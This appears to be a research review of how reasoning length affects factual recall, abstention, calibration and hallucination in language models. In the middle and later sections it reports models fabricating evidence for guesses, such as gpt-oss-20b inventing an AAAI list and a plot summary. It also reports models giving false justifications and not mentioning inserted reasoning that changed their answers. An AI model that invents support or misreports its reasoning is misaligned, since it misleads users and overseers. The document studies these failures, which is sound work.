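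Pass@k does not penalize wrong answers. A model that names the wrong person 99 times and the right person once gets full marks at k = 100, but a user who asks once will almost certainly get a false answer. A high score is good evidence that the model can recall a fact, but it does not show how often the model fabricates.

### Filler text and recalled facts

A language model performs a fixed number of computing steps for each token. Generating more tokens before answering lets it do more computation, and later tokens can draw on the internal results of earlier ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether this extra computation helps even if the text means nothing. They replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer.

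Compared with no thinking, the filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence, used as a control, helped less. The control matters because having more training examples in thinking mode could by itself make a model do better in that mode.

In one case, the researchers asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. Without thinking, the model said 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, though in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also got the year right after long filler text, but not after a single "Let me think." A correct answer to one question could easily be luck, especially when the two answers are only a year apart, so the averages are better evidence.

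On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler generally improved pass@k until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, but pass@k declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that gains also level off and then shrink at very long lengths across several tasks and models. It also cites an experiment in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. Earlier commercial models had gained nothing from filler.

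Filler contains no factual claims, so the decline suggests that length alone can make recall worse, even when a reasoning trace contains nothing false. However, models don't normally generate anything like thousands of tokens of one repeated sentence, and recall may not start to decline at the same length in real traces.

Filler never matched real thinking on pass@k, which suggests that the content of a trace matters too. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying a computation's state from one processing cycle to the next. A trace that names a relevant person or date can carry an intermediate result this way, but the filler's words can't, because they are the same for every question.

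To test the effect of a trace's content, Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to extract the factual statements from each trace. They removed any that merely repeated the question or gave away either the correct answer or the answer the model had chosen. They then gave the remaining facts back to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its trace with thinking on. For comparison, they also gave it meaningless text of similar length.

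In one test, the researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from that list, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It again answered Birendra. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. This case especially favours thinking because the first nine kings in the sequence lead naturally to the tenth.

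On both sets of questions, the recalled facts helped considerably more than the filler, and a short list of them recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the facts worked as well as full thinking and used far less text. The list could still contain the answer in some other context, but when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank and remained well above that of filler.

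Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts account for most of the benefit, but this depends on the measure. The model answered 27.9% of questions correctly with ordinary thinking (on 975 of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions), only slightly more than the 26.2% it got with filler (on all 1,000). Extra computation alone may therefore provide most of the gain for a user who asks once. Recalled facts matter more for reaching answers that the model rarely produces. They can also be false, and traces with false facts were less likely to end in a correct answer.

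Training can also make stored facts easier to recall without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer immediately and rewarded correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not simply memorize the answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46%. Before the training, the models could usually produce the same facts if the researchers sampled 256 answers, which suggests that training mainly made existing knowledge easier to retrieve. The training made almost no difference on SimpleQA, where these small models got only about 4–5% right.

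### A limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues proved that thinking cannot supply a fact the model has no information about. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from general patterns. It assumes that each question has a list of possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and that the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. A stranger's birthday nearly fits this description.

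Let A be the true answer, p̂ the trained model, T everything it generates while thinking, and R̂ its final answer. If the model has no outside source, they form a chain:

A → p̂ → T → R̂

Training may have brought information about the birthday into the model's weights. Once training ends, the trace can depend on the true date only through those weights, and the final answer can depend on it only through the trace. A result called the data-processing inequality then gives

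I(A; R̂) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; p̂).

Here I(A; X) is the mutual information between A and X, or how much learning X reduces uncertainty about A. All three quantities assume that the question is given. The inequality holds however long the model thinks, and also if it samples many answers and takes a vote, but it does not hold for a model with a search tool because search can bring in new information.

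Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a lower bound on the error rate:

P(R̂ ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂) + ln 2) / ln m.

Natural logarithms measure information in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A birthday has 365 possible dates, ignoring leap years, so ln m is about 5.90, and ln 2 is about 0.69. If the model has no information about the date, its error rate is at least 1 − 0.69/5.90, or 88%. If it has 2 nats of information, its error rate is at least 1 − 2.69/5.90, or 54%.

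A model with no information can only guess, so it will be wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time, well above the 88% minimum. The bound is loose mainly because the proof allows for as much uncertainty about whether the answer is right as there is about a coin toss, when the answer is almost certainly wrong.

With 2 nats, the actual error rate depends on what form the information takes. If it narrows every birthday to about 49 equally likely days, the best guess is wrong 98% of the time. If the model stores about a third of people's birthdays in full and knows nothing about the rest, it is wrong 66% of the time. The error rate may be higher if the weights contain information that the model cannot retrieve. The bound also weakens if some answers are much more likely than others. For example, a model that knows nothing about a particular Brazilian novelist can still guess correctly that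 the books are in Portuguese.

The proof does not by itself predict that longer thinking will produce more fabrications. Fano's bound counts "I don't know" as an error, so a model that always abstains satisfies it without making anything up. Zhao and colleagues therefore derive a separate bound for the hallucination ratio:

hallucination ratio ≥ answer rate − (I(A; p̂) + ln 2) / ln m.

For birthdays the model has no information about, the last term is about 12%. If the model answers 20% of the questions, at least 8% of all its responses must be fabrications, and if it answers 60%, at least 48% must be. More thinking therefore leads to more fabrication on such questions if it makes the model answer much more often, but the proof doesn't establish whether it will.

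### Why the first few hundred tokens help most

Thinking can recover a fact that a model has stored but finds hard to reach, and it cannot recover one that is absent. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies, which also compared different things. Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared shorter thinking with longer thinking. When Zhao and colleagues did switch thinking on and off, they too found that it often helped. These are their SimpleQA results with thinking off and then with a small amount of it, between about 190 and 620 tokens on average:

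| Model | Correct answers, off → on | Wrong answers, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% |

GPT-5's accuracy doubled. The two small Qwen models got no more answers right, perhaps because they had not stored the facts, but they abstained more and so gave far fewer wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more right answers and more wrong ones. So better recall and less fabrication do not always go together.

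Further thinking brought much smaller gains in accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues raised the thinking budget of the two Gemini 2.5 models from 256 to 1,024 tokens, accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points, partly because the smallest budget often cut their reasoning short. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens did not improve accuracy further. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed.

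A likely explanation is that models recall the easily reachable facts early, leaving additional thinking with facts that are absent or very hard to retrieve. The information limit explains only the failures on absent facts. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 with thinking failed to recall 12% of the facts despite having encoded them, and another 4% that it had not encoded. Most of these failures therefore involved facts the model had encoded, and better thinking could in principle recover some of them.

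It is unclear whether longer thinking would help models recall the remaining facts. For models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues used only the default thinking settings. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of thinking but did not test which facts the models had stored. Running WikiProfile at several effort levels would show how many of the remaining facts models can recall by thinking longer.

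## How longer thinking changes confidence and the decision to answer

A model that cannot recall a fact can decline to answer, so whether longer thinking leads to more fabrications depends partly on how it affects the decision to answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by varying how long each of 14 models thought. In several of them, longer thinking produced many more answers but few more correct ones. It is less clear whether longer thinking also raises confidence in other ways, because researchers measure confidence differently and their results conflict.

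### Fourteen models with more and less thinking

Zhao and colleagues used three closed-book tests. They took 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what ordinary people look up (e.g. "highest hockey stadium in india"). They also used all 824 questions from FRAMES, which require a model to combine several facts. One question is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

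They changed the reasoning effort of six models and the thinking budget of three. For the other five, all open models, they appended "Wait" up to 12 times. They told every model except GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to say "I don't know" when unsure, and they told Claude to use its whole thinking budget. These were the clearest changes on SimpleQA:

| Model | Change in thinking | Change in hallucination ratio |
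|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low → high effort | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | Low → high effort | More than +15 points |
| o3-mini | Low → high effort | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | Low → high effort | +9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger thinking budget | More than +5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | Low → high effort | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | "Wait" appended | More than −12 points |

The four OpenAI models in the table used at least eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low. Zhao and colleagues defined a steady trend as a change of more than 2 points in the same direction at every step, and most of the 14 models did not show one. Four of the five models whose ratio clearly rose come from OpenAI, so the effect may be due as much to how OpenAI trained its models as to reasoning length. The effect may also depend on the question, since gpt-oss-20b fabricated less at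 medium effort than at low on Jung and Gonen's invented terms.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's hallucination ratio rose at least partly because the smallest thinking budget, 256 tokens, had kept it low by interrupting the model. In one case, the researchers asked about the size of a bail bond from 2006. With 256 tokens, the model ran out of room before it had finished thinking and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished thinking and gave a wrong figure.

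Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini 200 very hard research questions, with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the longest setting as at the shortest, but its accuracy did not change and its hallucination ratio rose by more than 10 percentage points. In this model, longer thinking therefore added fabrications only when the model could not search for new information.

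### More answers or less reliable answers

A change in the hallucination ratio can come from either of its two factors, the answer rate and the error rate when answering. Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA results give these values for the two factors, with thinking off and then with a small amount of it:

| Model | Answer rate, off → on | Error rate when answering, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% → 56% | 55% → 26% |
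| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 63% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% → 71% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% → 72% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% → 33% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53% → 37% | 92% → 91% |

Thinking made the two GPT-5 models much more reliable on the questions they answered. The other four models' reliability hardly changed, so how much they fabricated depended mainly on how many questions they answered.

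Thinking can also lead a model to answer more questions while getting a smaller share of its answers wrong. On FRAMES, GPT-5's hallucination ratio rose from 10.4% without thinking to 15.4% with it, because the share of questions it answered rose from a quarter to 80%. Few users would prefer the version without thinking, since thinking raised accuracy from 15% to 65% and cut the error rate when answering from 42% to 19%.

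Zhao and colleagues looked at individual SimpleQA questions that a model answered wrongly at one thinking setting but not at the other. When gpt-oss-20b moved from low to high effort, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. On the other two tests, the figure was above 85%. Grok-3 mini fabricated less at high effort, mostly by abstaining rather than by recalling more facts. It abstained on 93% of the questions it no longer answered wrongly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure was 89%.

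The 95% is not very surprising, because a small model has few correct answers to lose. With ordinary thinking, Qwen3-8B got about 3 of every 100 SimpleQA questions right and declined 67. If some of those 70 responses had turned into wrong answers at random, about 95% of the new errors would still have replaced abstentions. The totals are better evidence, because accuracy changed little as effort rose, which means most of the extra wrong answers must on balance have replaced abstentions.

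A model's error rate when answering can rise along with its answer rate, as GPT-5's did on SimpleQA. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5's F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those it answers, stayed at around 52% even with ten times as many reasoning tokens. Together with the 9-point rise in wrong answers, this implies that at high effort GPT-5 answered about 11 more questions in every 100 and gave about 9 more wrong answers. Its error rate when answering rose from 26% to roughly 36%. This could happen even if GPT-5 became no worse at any particular question, because the questions it had declined at low effort were probably the ones it knew least about.

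Reasoning models also declined fewer questions than ordinary chat models, though comparisons between models cannot isolate the effect of length. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types at the same size on SimpleQA and FreshQA, which includes questions with false premises. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined 2,492 questions, while two reasoning models built from the same base declined 76 and 63. DeepSeek-V3 declined 480 and DeepSeek-R1 declined 81. When the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models answered questions that the ordinary model had declined, they were right less than 4% of the time. R1 was right on 11% of the questions that V3 had declined.

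*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness on questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Reasoning models did worse on these than on answerable questions, and tended to write long chains of thought when they should have abstained. The non-reasoning versions of the same models were, on average, better at abstaining than at answering.

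More computation can reduce guessing. Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common response. The hallucination ratio fell for all five, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Again, most of the improvement came from abstaining, probably because invented answers differ between attempts, while "I don't know" is always the same and so is often the most common response. A single long chain of thought has no such safeguard, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it accumulates made-up support for an early guess.

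In experiments from *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025), a model's answer counted only if the model's confidence exceeded a fixed threshold. More thinking helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but with a high threshold it also let more answers through, and a smaller share of them were right. This suggests that if longer thinking raises a model's confidence and its threshold for answering stays the same, the model could answer more questions, including some it should decline.

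### Three ways to measure confidence

Wei and colleagues measured confidence using the percentages that models stated and the agreement between repeated answers. Researchers can also use the probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its answer, if the developer makes those probabilities available. These three measures can move in different directions for the same model.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

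calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 80 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60 right, and 20 answers at 60% confidence and gets 10 right. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14.

A reasoning model's calibration error can fall just because it gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. For example, a model that claims 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 0.50 if it is right 40% of the time and 0.30 if it is right 60% of the time. For this reason, some researchers also measure ranking, meaning how reliably a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

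### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

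A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 provides better evidence than Qwen3-32B. When the researchers prevented the distilled model from thinking, its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.150. With a chain of thought, the error was 0.042, while accuracy was only 3 points higher. Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off should be the cleanest of these comparisons, but the published tables give identical figures in every column for Qwen3 with thinking on and QwQ, a different model, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

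Zeng and colleagues tested the same distilled model against the same ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and found worse calibration on factual questions. The first two rows below come from Yoon and colleagues, and the last two from Zeng and colleagues:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary → reasoning | Calibration error, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 |
| NonambigQA (unambiguous Google queries) | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
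| FreshQA | 35% → 36% | 0.438 → 0.483 |
| SimpleQA | 5% → 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 |

The reasoning model appears better calibrated than the ordinary model on the easier tests and worse on the harder ones. Yoon and colleagues noticed that it rarely stated a confidence below 55%. Such a model can be well calibrated when it gets 73% of questions right, but it will be far too confident when it gets 7% right. The two teams also used different prompts. In Zeng and colleagues' test, the ordinary model declined many of the hard questions, so its calibration score excluded them. On the questions that both models attempted, the reasoning model's calibration error was still higher, at 0.640 compared with 0.591.

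Larger models may avoid the problem. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.324, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, although R1 declined far fewer questions.

Yao and colleagues asked models each TriviaQA question ten times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. Whether calibration improved or worsened depended on how developers had trained the model to reason. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone. It also rose for two models trained with fine-tuning alone, from 0.110 to 0.183 and from 0.112 to 0.127. These results cover only one or two models per method, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

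Their results look worse for reasoning than Yoon and colleagues' partly because they compared reasoning models with base models, which have learned only to predict text. Yoon and colleagues used chat models, which developers had already trained further. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models are well calibrated when they answer immediately, and later training can worsen their calibration. Letting base models reason also worsened it, but by making them underconfident, whereas the usual complaint is that reasoning makes models overconfident.

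Yao and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal states still held usable information about uncertainty. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's hidden state at the end of a question whether its answer would be right. They report that the probe worked less well on models with only one kind of training, and conclude that these models had partly lost the information. This result is doubtful because nine of the ten probe accuracies in the paper are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA. For one model, the figure is 15.5%, although a probe that predicted "wrong" every time would have been right about 84% of the time. The numbers may have been put in the wrong table.

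### Stated confidence as thinking gets longer

Comparing a model with and without thinking does not show what happens when it thinks for longer. Yoon and colleagues found that a reasoning model's calibration improved steadily as its chain of thought got longer. When they appended "Wait" to prolong the thinking, calibration did not reliably improve further.

They also edited the reasoning chains of the distilled R1 model to see what had helped its calibration. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.109, because the model then stated higher confidence. Removing the passages where it considered alternatives or backtracked raised the error to 0.161. Useful doubt therefore seems to come from the content of the chain, and a longer chain may add no new reason for doubt.

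Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They took 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, whose scientists label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, with thinking budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. As the budget grew from zero to 384 tokens, the model's overstatement of the scientists' confidence rose from 6% to 21%. On a similar task about causes of cancer, it rose from 16% to 36% with a 320-token budget.

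Unlike Yoon and colleagues' experiment, this one asked Gemini to judge how certain scientists were about a claim, not how certain it was of its own judgment. A model could overrate the evidence on sea levels and still report low confidence in its label. The study also varied thinking in only one model, and the gap between the best and worst thinking budgets was just 28 of the 300 climate statements. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites it as evidence that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, but the study's design can't support a claim that broad.

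In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer questions at low, medium and high effort and state their confidence in their answers. The effect on calibration depended on how much the extra effort improved accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the calibration error by 5.5 points, averaged over the two models. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error rose by much more.

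Their most useful result concerns questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the model's average stated confidence. From low to high effort, that confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. The increases are small, and both models date from early 2025. But the result avoids the main weakness of calibration error, which is that it can change simply because accuracy changes.

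Mei and colleagues then showed each model's reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws before giving a new confidence figure. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

Zeng and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern on science questions, where models, especially DeepSeek-R1, stated lower confidence after longer chains of thought. But Zeng's team compared different questions, and a hard question can cause both a long chain and low confidence. Mei and colleagues compared the same questions at different settings, which is the better test of the effect of length.

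Training can also change how reasoning affects stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training a model to reason by rewarding only correct answers made its calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy) much worse on new kinds of tasks. Calibration on new tasks improved when the rewards also depended on it.

### Token probabilities and agreement between answers

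Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, help to explain why the measures conflict. They tested models that answer questions about images, comparing the same model with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and an ordinary model with its reasoning-trained version. Reasoning usually made the models more accurate, but it also made token probabilities a worse guide to which answers were right.

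Their explanation is that a trace usually reaches a conclusion before the final answer begins. The model then only has to repeat that conclusion, so it assigns the answer a high probability whether or not it is correct. In one example, a model measured something 2 inches long as 3 inches. The probability of that answer rose as the trace settled on it and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning, because by then it mostly showed that the answer matched the trace.

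Longer traces had lower token probabilities on average, so length was not the cause. Agreement among ten separate attempts remained a good guide to correctness, and often became a better one, because each attempt produced a new trace that could reach a different conclusion. Results for stated confidence were mixed. Welch and colleagues did not test recall without images, so their study does not settle the disagreement between Yoon and colleagues and Lacombe and colleagues. But the same mechanism could affect any model that names its answer while thinking.

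### Which kind of confidence increases

The best-supported claim is that longer thinking can make a model answer when it would otherwise have abstained. Several models, most of them from OpenAI, abstained much less when they thought longer, though at least two abstained more. Weaker evidence, mainly from o3-mini, suggests that longer thinking raises the probability a model states for its own wrong answers. The effect was much smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Thinking briefly instead of not at all often improves calibration, at least on questions of moderate difficulty.

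In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a response as confident if its wording does not explicitly express uncertainty. By this definition, "I'm not sure, but maybe 2005" is not a hallucination even if the year is wrong, because the reader has been warned. When they surveyed 24 researchers who had published on hallucination, 23 agreed that such answers should be counted separately, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

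Zhao and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether longer thinking changes how models word their answers. They told models to put the answer on its own line after the word "Answer", which leaves little room for a hedge, and they did not record hedges when grading. Mei and colleagues asked models for a numerical confidence rating instead. Yoon and colleagues observed that reasoning models often hedge in their traces, but users of many commercial models never see the trace. A model could therefore express doubt at length while reasoning and still give the user an answer with no hedge. Researchers could test whether longer thinking makes this more common by letting one model answer freely at several effort levels and counting the wrong answers that carry no warning.

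## How false claims inside the reasoning lead to false answers

At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b abstained when asked what year John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI. At high effort, it incorrectly answered 2005. Zhao and colleagues published both traces, and the longer one shows how a guess can become a confident answer without any new information. Other researchers have fact-checked large numbers of traces, or inserted errors into traces to see how models respond.

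### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

At high effort, the model suggested 2008 three times before it wrote that AAAI had recognized Mylopoulos "maybe in 2005". It gave no reason for the change, but soon produced support for the new date. It wrote that it remembered reading a sentence announcing the award, that his CV "maybe" listed the fellowship under 2005, and then that it had read AAAI's own list for that year, with his name on it. It concluded "I'm fairly sure it's 2005", although it had written several times that it was not certain and had repeated the instruction to answer only if sure.

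The model had no search tool, so it generated the announcement, the CV entry and the list from the same weights as the guess, and none of them was evidence that the guess was right. Once "2005" was in the trace, the model was also more likely to repeat that year in later sentences about the fellowship, whether or not it was right.

In the same trace, the model also falsely wrote that AAAI began naming Fellows in 2001. This made the correct answer harder to reach, because accepting the claim meant ruling out 1993, the year Mylopoulos received the award.

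In a second pair of traces, the same false claim led to different outcomes. The question was who the main villain is in a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the correct answer is Handsome Jack, from *Borderlands 2* (2012). At both low and high effort, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, so it looked for a game from 2014. At low effort, it became uncertain and abstained. At high effort, it settled on an invented villain, an alien ship called "The Ark", and supported this answer with a plot summary that it attributed to Wikipedia.

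Zhao and colleagues also measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The SimpleQA traces were more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer came after roughly three times as many tokens as at low effort, and about twelve times as many tokens followed it. In a small sample of traces, the wrong answer also recurred more often at higher effort.

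Zhao and colleagues describe this as consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The published traces show that a reasoning model can invent support for a guess and then give the guess as its answer, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. The position figures cover only wrong answers, and right answers may also appear early and recur. The model might also have answered 2005 without the invented support.

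The idea that one false claim leads to others is older than reasoning models. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. Both models nearly always answered yes or no first and explained afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and justified this by factoring it into 13 × 745, which is 9685. When the researchers asked about such false justifications separately, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own as false and ChatGPT recognized 67%. The models had apparently made many claims they could recognize as false in order to stay consistent with an answer they had already given, which Zhang and colleagues called snowballing.

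Telling the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors. Without reasoning, GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong on average. With reasoning, its error rate was at most 30% on the hardest of the three question sets. But a false step in the reasoning could still lead to more false claims. About 95% of the answers that GPT-4 still got wrong contained a false claim that it could identify as false when asked separately.

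### Traces with and without false facts

Gekhman and colleagues examined whether traces that contain false facts end in wrong answers more often. They used the facts they had extracted from Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces (100 traces for each of 2,000 questions). They again left out any that gave away the answer, because a wrong answer stated in the trace would have counted as a false fact and made the comparison circular. Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, then checked each remaining fact separately.

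On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces without a false claim led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The researchers left out traces that contained no factual claims and traces with claims that the checker could not confirm or refute.

They report that the checker was almost 100% accurate, but they verified only 20 of its verdicts by hand. A checker that was wrong 14% of the time would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time. They also told the checker to count a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some obscure but true facts may have counted as false.

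A larger problem is that hard questions can cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces containing false facts and at least ten without. They plotted each question as a point, with its success rate without false facts on the horizontal axis and its success rate with them on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the fitted line passes through zero, a slope of 0.84 means that a question answered correctly in 50% of traces without false facts would be answered correctly in 42% of traces with them.

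This gap is much smaller than the overall one. On EntityQuestions as a whole, traces with false facts succeeded less than half as often as the others, but a slope of 0.86 suggests that they succeeded about 86% as often on the same question. Most of the overall gap on that test therefore seems to come from question difficulty. The slopes may also overstate the effect, because a success rate estimated from as few as ten traces varies a lot by chance, and such variation on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. The average difference between the two success rates would be a better measure.

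Even if traces with false claims clearly ended in wrong answers more often than other traces for the same question, this would only be a correlation. Suppose a model is asked where a novelist was born and, in some traces, confuses her with another writer of the same name. Those traces will contain false claims about her books and end with the wrong birthplace. The confusion causes both errors, so correcting the claims about the books would not necessarily correct the answer.

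### What models do with inserted errors

Researchers can test whether the content of a trace affects the answer by changing the trace and letting the model continue. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted short pieces of reasoning into the traces of three models. Across 45,000 samples, this reliably changed the models' answers. When asked to explain the change, the models failed to mention the most extreme insertions more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead. Asking a model why it gave a false answer is therefore a poor way to find the false claim behind it.

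However, models often detect errors inserted into their mathematical reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. The researchers cut off a model's correct trace at one of five points, usually changed only the last step, and had the same model continue eight times. In one problem, they inserted the false claim that multiplying a two-digit number by 9 always gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem.

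In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all of the problems in at least five of the eight attempts. Errors inserted early did more harm than late ones. The smallest model recovered least well, and recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97–99% of problems even when it took over a weaker model's edited trace, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 65–68%, whichever model had written the trace.

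Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover from errors. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after an inserted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers reworded a trace without changing its meaning, the share fell to 7–8% and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any inserted error. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing hedges from a trace made a model overconfident.

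Recovering from a false statement also takes extra text. In seven of the nine models, inserting one made the trace 11–21% longer, not counting the statement itself. Long traces and errors can therefore be correlated because errors make traces longer, not only because long traces produce errors.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* after inserting longer passages at the start of a model's thinking. Some passages were complete wrong solutions written by a weaker model, and others answered a slightly different question. In one case, the question asked for the value of a polynomial at 8, and the inserted solution confidently gave 1/9 when the right answer was 3/56.

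| Inserted text | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One false mathematical statement | von Recum and colleagues | Models nearly always recovered |
| One wrong reasoning step | von Recum and colleagues | Models nearly always recovered |
| A complete wrong solution | Yang and colleagues | Accuracy fell sharply |
| A complete solution to a slightly different question | Yang and colleagues | Accuracy fell sharply |
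| Reasoning about an unrelated question | Both | Models usually recovered in the first study but often continued the unrelated reasoning in the second |
| Rambling without any content | Yang and colleagues | Accuracy fell less |

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution helped considerably, but the models still did much worse than when they solved the problem from scratch. They were also poor at recognizing a wrong solution when asked directly whether it was correct.

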